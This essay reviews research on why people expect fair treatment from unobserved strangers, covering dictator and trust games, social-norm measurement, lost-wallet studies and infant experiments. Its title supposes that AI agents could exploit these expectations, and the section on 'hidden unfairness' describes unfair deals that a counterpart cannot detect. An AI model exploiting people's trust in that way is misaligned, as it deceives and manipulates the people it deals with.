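# Why people expect fairness without reputation or enforcement, and how AI agents could exploit it

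## The games, the two kinds of expectation and what "unobserved" means

People regularly deal with strangers they will never meet again and could not punish, yet they tend to expect a fair share from them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study this expectation mostly through small games played for real money. In these games, the experimenter can remove the usual reasons for treating someone well and see what people still do and expect.

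*Humans expect generosity* (Brañas-Garza, Rodríguez-Lara and Sánchez, 2017) describes a typical session, held at the University of Valencia in February 2013. Fifty students each divided 10 euros, in whole euros, between themselves and another student in the laboratory. The instructions made clear that keeping the whole sum was acceptable. The other student could not influence the division or respond to it, and numerical codes replaced names.

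Most people give away some of the ten euros, although narrow self-interest, where only one's own money counts, predicts that they would keep it all. Brañas-Garza and colleagues put the average gift at 20–30% of the sum, citing Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), a standard meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many separate experiments). The more exact figure is 28.3%, with 64% of the dividers giving something. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of such experiments, describes two peaks in the distribution of gifts, one at nothing and one at an equal split.

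The 20–30% average also depends on the divider's options and can change a good deal when they differ from the standard ones. Capraro and colleagues recount a 2007 experiment by the economist John List in which dividers held $10 and recipients $5. When dividers could give up to $5, about 70% of them gave something. When List also allowed them to take a dollar from the recipient, giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20% took the dollar. Zhang and Ortmann re-ran Engel's meta-analysis in 2014 and found it robust, except that an option to take lowered giving, where Engel had reported no significant effect.

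### Three games and the motives they leave out

Economists call the Valencia task a dictator game. One person, the dictator, divides a sum with another, the recipient, who must accept the division.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. Real responders often turn down low offers. In a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

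In the trust game, an investor may send any part of a sum to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A purely self-interested trustee returns nothing, and an investor who expects this sends nothing.

Experimenters can run all three as one-shot anonymous games, which the players play once without learning who the other is. This means players can't be generous now to get something in a later round, or build a reputation, at least among themselves. The games differ in whether a player can retaliate. The ultimatum responder can punish a stingy proposer by rejecting the offer, so a generous offer may come from fairness or from fear of rejection. It's probably some of both, since Capraro and colleagues cite several studies in which proposers offered more than they thought the responder would need to accept. The trustee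 moves last and, like a dictator, can't be punished, but may be returning the investor's favour. The investor may send money out of generosity or in the hope of getting more back.

The dictator game is therefore the cleanest test of the three, and most of the evidence on unenforced fairness comes from it. But the experimenter can still see how much each person gives unless the study is double-blind.

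### What others will do and what they think one ought to do

"I expect you to share" can be a forecast or a demand. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, calls the first an empirical expectation and the second a normative one. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do, usually based on how people have behaved in similar situations. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do, where "ought" implies an obligation. For example, someone who says that a cake ought to be cut into equal parts means that the person cutting it has a duty to the others. Bicchieri excludes advice that is merely prudent, such as saying that drivers ought to keep to the right only because they will get killed if they don't.

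The two kinds of expectation can be directly opposed. Bicchieri imagines a culture in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. A citizen there who needs a permit expects the official to want money, but may be quite sure that most people think the official shouldn't take it.

Either belief can also be wrong. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s with landlords in Oregon, who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. People who give blood for free likewise tend to expect others to do it only for money. In both cases, people's predictions of what others will do are too cynical. Her example of a mistaken normative expectation is a community where most women privately dislike wearing the veil, but each assumes the others wear it out of conviction and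 concludes that everyone thinks she ought to wear it too.

A person's own moral opinion differs from both kinds of expectation. Someone can think an equal split is right while believing that nobody else cares. Bicchieri (2014) argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that personal moral opinions, even about honesty, tend to predict behaviour poorly, and that beliefs about what one's group approves of predict it better.

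Both kinds of expectation are part of Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. A rule such as "divide equally" is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies and prefer to follow it when they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. These beliefs are sufficient for some people, while others also need to believe that somebody might reward or punish them. The norm can exist even when nobody is following it, if people would follow it given these beliefs but don't currently hold them. *Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) tested which of the two expectations matters more by manipulating what dictators believed. When the expectations conflicted, the dictators' choices tracked what they thought others did.

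Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, distinguish the two kinds of expectation by order of belief. An empirical expectation is first-order, a belief about behaviour. A normative expectation is second-order, a belief about what other people believe one should do. The dictator's guess at how much the recipient expects to get is also second-order, but it contains no "ought". For example, a dictator might think that the recipient expects 2 euros but believes she should get 5. A dictator who hates to disappoint people would go by the 2 euros, while one who wants to do what others consider right would go by the 5.

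### Measuring the two expectations

People lose nothing by misreporting how fair they expect others to be, so experimenters pay them for accurate predictions. In Valencia, the recipients guessed what their dictator had given. They earned 5 euros for an exact guess, 1 euro if they missed by one euro, and nothing if they were further off.

The payment rule encourages recipients to guess something close to the single amount they find most likely, rather than their average forecast. For example, a recipient might think her dictator was equally likely to have given 0 or 5. Her average forecast is 2.50, but guessing 2 or 3 would earn her nothing, while guessing 0 or 5 would earn her 2.50 on average. So even if most people guess 5, their average forecast could be well below 5.

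A prize for accurate guesses also lets recipients hedge. A recipient who guesses 0 wins the prize exactly when the dictator gives her nothing, so a low guess works as insurance. To avoid this, Brañas-Garza and colleagues recruited fifty outside observers a week later, who were paid for good guesses and received no part of any gift. Experimenters can also reward accurate second-order beliefs by asking the dictator to guess the recipient's guess and comparing the two.

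Paying people for accurate answers about normative expectations seems harder, because there is no act to check the answers against. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, got around this by paying raters to match each other. The raters read about a dictator game and judged every possible choice as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. At the end, the experimenters drew one choice at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to each rater whose answer matched the most common answer in the session. This rewards raters for reporting the norm they perceive, even if they disagree with it. For example, a rater who thinks that giving $4 out of $10 is perfectly fine, but suspects that most people would call it only "somewhat appropriate", does best to answer "somewhat appropriate".

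The four answers score −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. For a gift of $4 out of $10, 3% of the 107 raters chose the lowest answer, 30% the next, 61% the next and 7% the highest (the percentages are rounded). The mean is

(0.03 × −1) + (0.30 × −1/3) + (0.61 × 1/3) + (0.07 × 1) ≈ 0.14,

which is barely on the appropriate side. For a gift of $5, 83% chose the highest answer and the mean is 0.87.

Krupka and Weber had another 92 raters judge a version in which both players start with $5 and the dictator may give or take. The final splits are the same, but the route to them differs:

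| Final split (dictator, recipient) | Mean rating, dictator starts with $10 and gives | Mean rating, both start with $5 and dictator may take |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Taking looks worse than failing to give, even when everyone ends up with the same money, so the norm applies to the act as well as the outcome. The rating also jumps at the equal split. One more dollar raises it by 0.30 between $3 and $4, and by 0.73 between $4 and $5.

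To connect ratings with behaviour, Krupka and Weber assume that the value of an action *a* to the dictator is

*u*(*a*) = *V*(π(*a*)) + γ*N*(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the money the dictator keeps, *V* is what that money is worth to them, *N*(*a*) is the rating and γ is how much they care about the norm. Suppose, for simplicity, that every dollar is worth the same. In the giving version, moving from nothing to an equal split costs $5 and raises the rating by 1.67, so it is worthwhile for anyone with a γ above about 3. Giving $1 costs a dollar and raises the rating by only 0.16, which would take a γ above 6, and a person who cares that much does better still by giving $5. Run the same sum for $2, $3 and $4 and none of them is ever the best choice. Dictators should give nothing or half, which are the two peaks that experiments find. The sum is too neat, since some real dictators do give $2 or $3,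 and Krupka and Weber's own estimates allow for noisy choices. They put the price of acting appropriately at roughly $5, and the figure was fairly stable across several experiments.

The method assumes that people trying to guess each other's ratings will use the shared norm to do it. They could in principle settle on something else that stands out, such as a neutral middle answer, so Krupka and Weber left that option out. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, got the same ratings from dictators, recipients and third parties, which gives the method some support because self-serving answers should differ by role. Which group's norm the method measures depends on whom the raters have to match. In *When in Rome* (2022), Krupka, Weber and colleagues had US-born and foreign-born subjects rate tipping and punctuality while matching either someone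 from their university or someone chosen by place of birth. Researchers still use the procedure in much the same form, and Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, have applied it to divisions made by AI systems.

Equal division is by far the most approved choice in the dictator game, but the average gift is only 20–30%. A recipient who expects half may therefore be describing the norm, since an accurate prediction of what dictators give would be closer to a quarter.

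### Three ways of going unobserved

An unfair act can escape notice in several ways, and they leave the other person knowing very different things.

With a **hidden identity**, the counterpart (the person on the other side of the division or deal) sees what happened but not who did it. Brañas-Garza and colleagues report a session of this kind in La Paz, Mexico, in 2006. Each dictator got ten 20-peso notes, pocketed the ones they wanted to keep, left the rest in a large envelope and went out by the back door before the recipients came in. A recipient who knew the total and found one note could work out that the dictator had kept nine. She couldn't tell who had done it, but she learned something about how strangers behave. Ordinary dictator games are anonymous in this sense, and the averages above come from them.

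With a **hidden act**, nobody sees the deed. The classic example is the ring of Gyges in Plato's *Republic*, which makes its wearer invisible. In a laboratory version, people roll a die under a cup and report the number, and some numbers pay more than others. The experimenter can estimate how many people lied by comparing the group's reports with what fair dice produce, but cannot tell which ones. Bicchieri and Chavez, in *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, use the term "norm evasion" for deliberate, private violation of a norm. In the terms of *The Rules We Live By*, a hidden act separates people who comply because others expect it from people who comply only where someone might punish them. If enough people cheat in private, the public can also go on thinking that the norm is widely followed long after that has stopped being true.

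With **hidden unfairness**, the counterpart sees the act and knows who did it, but can't tell that it was unfair. Suppose a proposer offers 5 euros to a responder who believes that the sum is 10, when it is really 50. The responder can still reject the offer but sees no reason to. Anonymity wouldn't make the proposer any safer, and a good reputation might even survive the deal. The counterpart may also not know what other offers the proposer could have made. In *Behaving as expected*, Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) varied what players in an ultimatum game knew about the offers open to the proposer. Both behaviour and judgements of fairness changed with that information.

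## What people predict that unobserved strangers will do

Most research on predicted generosity uses dictator games in which only the dictator's identity is hidden. People are therefore guessing how generous strangers are when the strangers gain nothing by giving.

### Predicted gifts in the dictator game

Brañas-Garza and colleagues gathered 255 guesses from 205 people in three cities and paid for the accurate ones. In Valencia, the 50 recipients each guessed what their own dictator had given them and what someone else in the room had received. The 50 dictators guessed another dictator's gift after making their own, and the 50 outside observers also guessed a dictator's gift. In La Paz, 28 recipients guessed how many of the ten notes their dictator had left. In Granada, 27 students guessed the contents of envelopes that dictators had filled in an earlier experiment.

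These differences might well have changed the answers. A recipient could think wishfully about her own gift, but she has less reason to do so about somebody else's, and an observer gets no gift. Dictators have just been tempted to keep the money, so they might expect more selfishness. The temptation was probably greatest in La Paz, where 200 pesos would buy 25 beers in a local canteen. The Granada students never saw a dictator, which could have made fair treatment seem less likely.

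None of this made a detectable difference to the guesses. Half the sum was the most common guess in every group and accounted for 34% of guesses overall, while 60% of guesses were 4 or more out of 10. Zero accounted for only 10% of guesses overall and roughly 10–15% in most groups, although none of the Valencia recipients guessed zero for another recipient. Average guesses ranged from about 3.1 among the observers to 4.1 in La Paz, a spread that chance could easily produce. The Valencia recipients showed no sign of wishful thinking, guessing 3.4 on average for themselves and 4.0 for someone else.

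Brañas-Garza and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their abstract that the majority expect an equal split. Only about a third of the guesses were equal splits, whereas 83% of Krupka and Weber's raters, who judged norms rather than predicting behavior, gave the equal split the highest rating. The populations differ, but people who are paid to predict don't seem to simply recite the norm.

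The guesses were also fairly accurate in Valencia. Brañas-Garza and colleagues compared the distribution of guesses with the distribution of gifts and found no significant difference for either of the recipients' two sets of guesses, the observers' guesses or the dictators' guesses. These four results aren't independent, because all the guesses concern the same fifty dictators. If those dictators happened to be unusually generous, all four sets would look more accurate than they should. And with only fifty guesses in each set, an average error of half a euro could easily go unnoticed.

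### Where the guesses were too high

In La Paz and Granada, recipients expected significantly more than they got. Brañas-Garza (2009), in *Expected Behavior in the Dictator Game*, had already described both sessions. The group sizes and average guesses are the same in the two papers, so these are the same 55 recipients and count only once. The earlier paper has the full figures for La Paz:

| Notes out of ten | Dictators who left this many | Recipients who guessed this many |
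|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |
| More than 5 | 0 | 3 |

As a group, the recipients were exactly right about how many dictators would leave nothing, but they underestimated how many would leave small gifts. Twelve dictators left one or two notes, while only three recipients guessed one or two. The average guess was 4.14 notes and the average gift was 2.50. In Granada, on the same scale, the average guess was 3.92 and the average gift was 2.48.

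Predicting the overall pattern roughly is also much easier than guessing one stranger's gift. If we pair the La Paz guesses and gifts at random, about one pair in seven matches. A recipient who guessed a single note would have had a one in four chance of winning the 80-peso prize, but only one of the 28 recipients guessed that.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues attribute the overestimates to how much the dictators gave. The guesses were much the same everywhere, but dictators gave less in La Paz and Granada than in Valencia. The researchers cite earlier findings that people give less when the sum is large or when they have no direct contact with the recipient. On this account, recipients guess too high because they don't allow for circumstances that lead dictators to give less.

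The La Paz and Granada dictators gave about 25% of the sum, close to Engel's average, so they weren't especially mean. The Valencia dictators may have been the unusual ones, in which case a guess of nearly 4 out of 10 is too high for an ordinary group of dictators. High stakes can't explain the Granada result, because the sum there was only 5 euros. Inexperience doesn't explain the pattern either, because the Valencia students had never taken part in an experiment and guessed well, while the Granada students were used to experiments and still guessed too high.

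The La Paz dictators' predictions were very different from the recipients'. Of the 19 dictators who replied when asked at the end of the session what the other dictators had done, 45% thought the others had left nothing and 40% thought they had left half, while only about 10% of recipients predicted zero. The dictators' average prediction of 2.59 notes was almost perfect, but only because they greatly overestimated both how many people would leave nothing and how many would leave half, and these errors cancelled out.

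Brañas-Garza suggests that recipients see only a problem of fair division, with an obvious solution, while dictators also see the chance to keep everything and assume that others see it too. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Nine of the 28 dictators left the question blank, and the rest earned nothing for accuracy. When the fifty Valencia dictators answered a similar question for money, only about 10% predicted zero, the same share as among the recipients guessing what they would receive.

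The Valencia dictators tended to expect others to behave as they had. Half guessed that the other dictator had given exactly what they had, 30% guessed more, and 20% guessed less. The link was probably modest, however. Brañas-Garza and colleagues report r² = 0.28 with a p-value of 0.046, but with fifty people, that p-value fits r = 0.28, which would mean that guesses account for only about 8% of the variation in gifts. It's also unclear whether people give what they think is usual, or keep most of the money and then decide that everyone else does too. The La Paz dictators' guesses showed no relation to their gifts.

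### Predictions about men and women

The best evidence that people can predict average generosity comes from a larger experiment with a much smaller prize, reported in *Gender differences in altruism* (Brañas-Garza, Capraro and Rascón-Ramírez, 2016). The participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. 456 dictators each divided 20 cents, and 530 recipients guessed what some other dictator had given to some other recipient, earning another 20 cents if they were exactly right. Because the recipients weren't guessing their own gifts, they had no reason to hedge.

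Recipients who knew nothing about the dictator guessed 2.80 out of 10 on average, and the average gift was 2.74. The stake was tiny, but dictators gave away 27% of it, about the same share as in ordinary laboratory experiments.

Recipients' guesses changed when they learned the dictator's gender. They expected 2.33 from a man and 4.05 from a woman, while men actually gave 2.49 and women gave 3.04. They were right that women give more, but they expected a difference of 1.72 when the real one was 0.55. Both men and women overestimated the difference, women by somewhat more.

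The most common guesses, zero for a man and half for a woman, were also further apart than the averages. About half of the men did give nothing, and about half of the women gave an equal share. The Spanish and Mexican finding that people seldom expect a dictator to keep everything therefore doesn't hold for every kind of dictator, since keeping everything was these Americans' most common prediction about men.

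### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) studied people who did not know they were in an experiment, unlike players in a dictator game, who divide money supplied by the experimenter. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, hotels, post offices, museums, theatres, police stations and other public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. At the counter, they told an employee that they had found the wallet around the corner, were in a hurry and needed someone else to take care of it, then left without giving a name or asking for a receipt.

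The wallets were transparent card cases, so the employee could see their contents. Each held a shopping list, a key and three business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. Cohn and colleagues counted a wallet as reported if anyone wrote to the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and money did not significantly reduce it in any country. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the assistants also handed in wallets containing $94.15, and employees reported those most often.

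Cohn and colleagues then paid a bonus to the most accurate of 299 ordinary respondents for predicting the American results, and put the same questions to 279 leading academic economists:

| Money in the wallet | Reported (US, UK and Poland together) | Predicted for the US by ordinary respondents | Predicted for the US by economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
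| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

The ordinary respondents predicted the reverse of the actual order. Of these respondents, 64% thought reporting would fall as the sum rose, and 18% thought it would increase. The economists did a little better, with 49% predicting a fall and 29% a rise. When Cohn and colleagues asked the ordinary respondents to explain, their answers suggested that they expected more money to make people more selfish and less concerned about the owner. They gave little weight to people's reluctance to feel like thieves.

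On average across the three wallets, though, respondents predicted a reporting rate of 64%, slightly above the real rate of 60%, so they weren't simply cynical. They were too optimistic about the empty wallet and too pessimistic about the full one. We can compare these levels only roughly, because the predictions are for the United States alone and the real rates cover three countries. But reporting rose with the amount of money in all three countries, so respondents were wrong about the direction whichever country we use.

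Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain why people were more likely to report wallets with more money. Cohn and colleagues found that the effect of money didn't meaningfully depend on security cameras, on other people being present or, within the United States, on state laws about lost property. Nor were employees reporting the wallets and keeping the cash, since the wallets that the researchers collected still held over 98% of the money. Hope of a reward doesn't seem to explain the effect either, because people surveyed in the three countries didn't expect a larger reward for returning more money.

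Employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report a wallet containing money when it had no key. A stranger's key is useless to the person who keeps it, so the difference suggests that some employees cared about what the owner would lose.

The choice may not have been fully private. The owner couldn't know who had the wallet, and the assistant had left no way to follow up, but colleagues might have seen the wallet arrive. A hotel receptionist may also regard lost property as part of the job. Scientific American points out that the experiment doesn't show what happens to wallets that passers-by find on the street. Someone alone on an empty pavement has no job to do and no colleagues nearby, and might behave quite differently.

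### Does an email measure honesty in China?

Employees in China reported only 7% of the wallets without money, the lowest rate in the experiment. The critics mainly object that writing an email is a poor measure of honesty in China. If they are right, the rates from the 40 countries may reflect how people communicate as much as how honest they are.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment in ten Chinese cities but also went back for the wallets. Only 27.4% of the owners received an email, according to *中国人诚信度排名垫底?*, a NetEase news report on the dispute, but the researchers recovered 77.8% of the wallets. If recovery is the measure, an employee who puts a wallet in a drawer and waits for the owner has behaved honestly, although the original experiment would count this as a failure. FORRT's entry on *Civic honesty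 around the globe* in a register of replications classes the outcome as mixed, because the email rates were similar to the original ones but the recovery rate was much higher.

Three members of the original team, Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, defended the email measure in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*. Among the wallets that had contained money and that the Chinese team got back, money was missing from 13% when the employee hadn't emailed the owner and from 5% when the employee had. This suggests that keeping a wallet safe is a weaker sign of honesty than emailing the owner, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

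They also note that the effect of money on emails appeared again in China. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite when they counted only wallets that came back with everything still in them, but that comparison is biased because employees can't steal money from an empty wallet. Even if employees are equally honest in both conditions, some of the wallets with money will come back without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments in which money had no effect on honesty, and in 96% of them the comparison still made money appear to reduce honesty.

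The dispute also concerns collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual. Yang and colleagues had reported that employees kept wallets safe more often in more collectivist cities. One of their measures of collectivism was the share of farmland used for rice, and their statistical model also included a separate term for every city. Each city has only one rice figure, so the model could not separate the effect of rice from the effect of the city. Tannenbaum and colleagues showed that changing the baseline city could turn the estimate from strongly positive to strongly negative. When they removed this overlap, none of the 4,400 versions of the analysis they tried gave a significant result.

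The criticism of email has held up better. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) argue that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to take account of local norms. They found that Chinese respondents were much more likely to label their belongings with a contact on WeChat, a messaging app, than with an email address. The researchers then handed in 660 wallets without money in Beijing and Shanghai, each with a WeChat code for reaching the owner, and 59.3% were reported. They warn against comparing this directly with the original 7% because the designs differ in several ways. For example, most of the wallets also carried a message meant to encourage reporting.

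The problem with email mostly affects comparisons between countries, including any comparison of expected and actual honesty around the world. It matters less for the effect of money within a country, since finders have to write the same email whether the wallet is full or empty. It also does little to justify the American respondents' predictions, which were about their own country.

### Why the World Happiness Report finds people too pessimistic

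The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* (2025) compares expected and actual return rates and concludes that people are far too pessimistic about others. On average, the actual rate was 1.83 times the expected one. People expected a rate of 47% in the Nordic countries and 28% in the other countries, but the actual rates were 81% and 47%.

The expectations come from the World Risk Poll, part of Gallup's 2019 world survey. Interviewers asked people how likely they were to get back a lost wallet or other valuable object if a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer found it. The return rates are for the wallets containing money in Cohn and colleagues' study.

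For the United States, the expected return from a stranger was 34% in the poll, whereas Cohn and colleagues' respondents predicted 65% for a wallet with $13.45 in it. The two groups were answering different questions, so these figures don't contradict each other.

The most important difference is probably who finds the wallet. People in the poll were thinking about a stranger who comes across their wallet, perhaps in the street, while Cohn and colleagues' respondents were predicting what would happen to wallets handed in at banks, hotels and other institutions. Those respondents were also told how much money the wallets held and predicted only whether someone would report them. The poll didn't specify the contents and asked whether the wallet would be returned. So when the World Happiness Report compares the poll with the 40-country experiment, it is comparing what people expect of any stranger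 with what employees behind a counter did.

The way of counting differs too. Cohn and colleagues asked for percentages and offered a bonus for accuracy. People in the poll, with nothing riding on the answer, chose between "not at all likely", "somewhat likely" and "very likely", which the World Happiness Report scores as 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose that 50% of people choose the lowest answer, 32% the middle one and 18% the highest. The expected return rate is then

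(0.50 × 0) + (0.32 × 0.5) + (0.18 × 1) = 0.34,

or 34%, although nobody gave that number. Someone who answers "somewhat likely" may well have in mind a chance of more than half.

But the scoring probably can't explain the whole gap. An average of 0.34 means that at most 68% of Americans answered "somewhat likely". Even if all of them meant a 75% chance, the true expectation would be about 51%. The YouTuber Mark Rober dropped 200 wallets in 20 North American cities, 18 of them in the United States, and two-thirds came back. His experiment suits the survey question better because he dropped the wallets instead of taking them to a counter. In an earlier test in Toronto, people expected strangers to return 23% of lost wallets, but over 80% of the dropped ones came back. These are small experiments in one part of the world, but they suggest that North Americans underestimate how often strangers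 return lost wallets.

People seem better at ranking countries by honesty than at estimating how honest each one is. Across the 40 countries, expectations that strangers would return a wallet had a correlation of 0.62 with the rate at which wallets were reported. The correlation was 0.71 in *Reader's Digest*'s wallet drops in the 1990s, but only 0.19 when the magazine repeated them more recently in one city in each of 16 countries. Neither of the magazine's figures is very reliable, because each covers so few cities. The 40-country figure is also imperfect, because email is less common in some places than in others.

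### When predictions run too high and when too low

People tend to overestimate how much money a stranger will give away and underestimate how likely a stranger is to return money that belongs to someone else. One possible reason is that they underrate how much ownership matters to the stranger. In a dictator game, the recipient has no prior claim to the money, so although an equal split is an obvious standard, a dictator who leaves one note out of ten can still feel generous. Someone who keeps a lost wallet is taking the owner's money, and that is harder to see as anything else when the wallet holds more, an effect that Cohn and colleagues' respondents largely failed to anticipate.

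Respondents' error about the empty wallets seems to have a different explanation. They predicted that 73% would be reported, but employees in the three countries reported fewer than half. Someone who finds an empty wallet gains almost nothing by keeping it and only has to write an email to report it. Respondents seem to have considered whether anyone would want to steal such a wallet, and forgotten that people don't always get round to helping even when they don't mind doing it.

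The form of the question may also matter. Each of Cohn and colleagues' respondents predicted the results for all three sums, which made the money hard to ignore and suggested that larger sums are more tempting. Each recipient in La Paz saw only one sum. That might be why a larger stake didn't lower the recipients' guesses, while a larger sum in the wallet lowered most respondents' guesses. If so, people don't have a settled view of how money affects strangers' behavior, and apply the cynical theory mainly when something reminds them of it.

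In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning showed people short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one with money in a trust game. As with the fuller wallets, participants underestimated how many of the strangers would honour that trust, even when accurate estimates earned them money.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning argue that this pessimism survives because people discover their mistake when they trust a stranger who keeps the money, but not when they refuse to trust one who would have paid them back. Participants who found out how every stranger had behaved, including the ones they hadn't trusted, became less cynical than those who found out only about the ones they had. This can't explain why recipients overestimate gifts, since recipients see what they get whatever they expected. But people rarely receive anonymous shares of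 a stranger's windfall outside the laboratory, so they may base their predictions mostly on what seems fair.

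## Expectations of fairness in infants and across societies

If people predict a stranger's gift by asking what would be fair, they could have been born with their idea of fairness or learned it from the people around them. Psychologists have looked for this idea in infants, who have had little time to learn local customs, and anthropologists have compared adults with very different customs.

### How psychologists time an infant's surprise

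Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look at different events, assuming that infants look longer at events that go against their expectations. If infants look longer at an unfair division than at a fair one, the researchers conclude that the infants expected a fair division.

Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, tested 40 nine-month-olds this way in their first experiment:

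1. The infant sits on a parent's lap in front of a puppet stage, where two identical penguins sway from side to side as if alive.
2. A woman opens a window in the side wall, brings in two cookies and announces them. The penguins cheer.
3. She gives each penguin one cookie, or gives both to the same penguin, and leaves. The penguins look down and stop moving.
4. The timing starts here. Two hidden observers, who can't see the stage, press a button whenever the infant is looking at it. The trial ends when the infant looks away for two seconds in a row, after at least eight seconds of looking, or has looked for 45 seconds in total.

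The parent's eyes stay closed during the test. Each infant saw only one outcome, so the researchers compared the average looking times of different groups. They ran three more experiments with the same basic design, the last with four-month-olds and Elmo puppets:

| What happened on stage | Age | Unequal outcome | Equal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman gives two cookies to lively puppets | 9 months | 23.0 s | 14.1 s |
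| Same, but the puppets never move or speak | 9 months | 14.3 s | 16.4 s |
| Woman removes covers, then gives two cookies | 9 months | 22.6 s | 14.6 s |
| Woman removes covers and the cookies are already there | 9 months | 14.1 s | 16.8 s |
| Woman divides two cookies between placemats | 9 months | 22.8 s | 15.4 s |
| Woman divides four cookies between placemats (3:1 or 2:2) | 9 months | 17.8 s | 20.6 s |
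| Woman gives two cookies to lively puppets | 4 months | 25.1 s | 12.0 s |
| Same, but the puppets never move or speak | 4 months | 16.0 s | 15.6 s |

Infants didn't look longer when the cookies lay in front of lifeless puppets, as they should have if they simply liked looking at two cookies side by side. They also showed no preference when the woman merely uncovered cookies that were already there, so they didn't seem to think that similar animals should own similar amounts. The placemats addressed the concern that infants were reacting to the woman ignoring one of the penguins, because she pushed one mat towards each penguin whatever was on it.

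Across the four experiments, the infants who saw two cookies divided between lively puppets looked longer at the unequal outcome, with a pooled effect size (*d*) of 1.34 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.82). This is the difference between the average looking times divided by the typical spread among infants, and psychologists usually call values above 0.8 large.

However, each average in the table comes from only ten infants, and the result for four-month-olds depends heavily on which infants the researchers excluded. They left out four who had watched lively puppets get one cookie each and had stared for the full 45 seconds. Including only those four would raise the average for the equal outcome from 12.0 to 21.4 seconds, compared with 25.1 for the unequal one. The researchers also excluded two other infants in that group as outliers. An infant who stares for 45 seconds may just be fascinated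 by Elmo, so leaving out such infants isn't unreasonable, but it removes much of the evidence against the conclusion.

### Fifteen-month-olds who share

Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), in *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, found a smaller effect in older infants. The 47 infants watched films in which a woman divided crackers or milk between two other people while a black screen hid the amounts. Each infant then saw a still picture of an equal split and one of an unequal split, such as three crackers for one person and one for the other. On average they looked at the unequal picture for 10.6 seconds and the equal one for 8.1 (*d* = 0.47). When the same food appeared without the people, the times were 7.1 and 7.4 seconds, respectively.

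The infants also chose the toy they preferred from a pair, received the other one as well, and then heard a stranger ask for one. Twelve gave the preferred toy, 14 gave the other toy, and 12 gave nothing. Eleven of the 12 who gave the preferred toy had looked longer at the unfair picture, while 12 of the 14 who gave the other toy had looked longer at the fair one.

Schmidt and Sommerville take this as evidence that the looking times measure something moral. The woman's movement towards the person who got more lasted 15% longer, and they suggest that the less generous infants followed this physical cue and were surprised when the amounts turned out equal. This explanation could be right, but it makes the method harder to check because it fits a longer look at either picture.

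### When the expectation appears

Ziv and Sommerville (2016), in *Developmental differences in infants' fairness expectations from 6 to 15 months*, tested 150 infants with divisions of 3:1 and 2:2. They found no expectation of fairness at six or nine months and concluded that it develops between six and 12 months. Around the age when it develops, infants who had begun to share in daily life were more likely to expect fairness, which suggests that experience plays a part.

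The nine-month-olds in the puppet experiments also failed to react to a 3:1 division, so this result contradicts those experiments less than it seems to. The two teams mostly disagree about the explanation. Ziv and Sommerville think infants acquire the expectation towards the end of the first year. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues think infants have it much earlier but at first can't apply it to harder cases. Four cookies may be too many for younger infants to keep track of, or three and one may look too similar. Infants may also notice only whether each puppet gets something. The researchers propose testing divisions such as 7:1, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

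If infants are surprised only when somebody gets nothing, the finding shows that they expect everyone to be included, which is a much weaker expectation than equality. The dictator-game players in La Paz who kept nine notes and left one would satisfy it.

Evidence about which experiences matter is inconsistent. Ziv and Sommerville found that older infants with siblings paid more attention to unfairness, but siblings made no detectable difference in the puppet experiments. Meristo, Szepanski and Strid (2025), in *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, looked at siblings, peers and caregivers together. They showed 54 Swedish 18-month-olds a cartoon mouse bringing four bananas to two monkeys, then showed a 3:1 and a 2:2 split side by side. Thirty-five looked longer at the unequal split.

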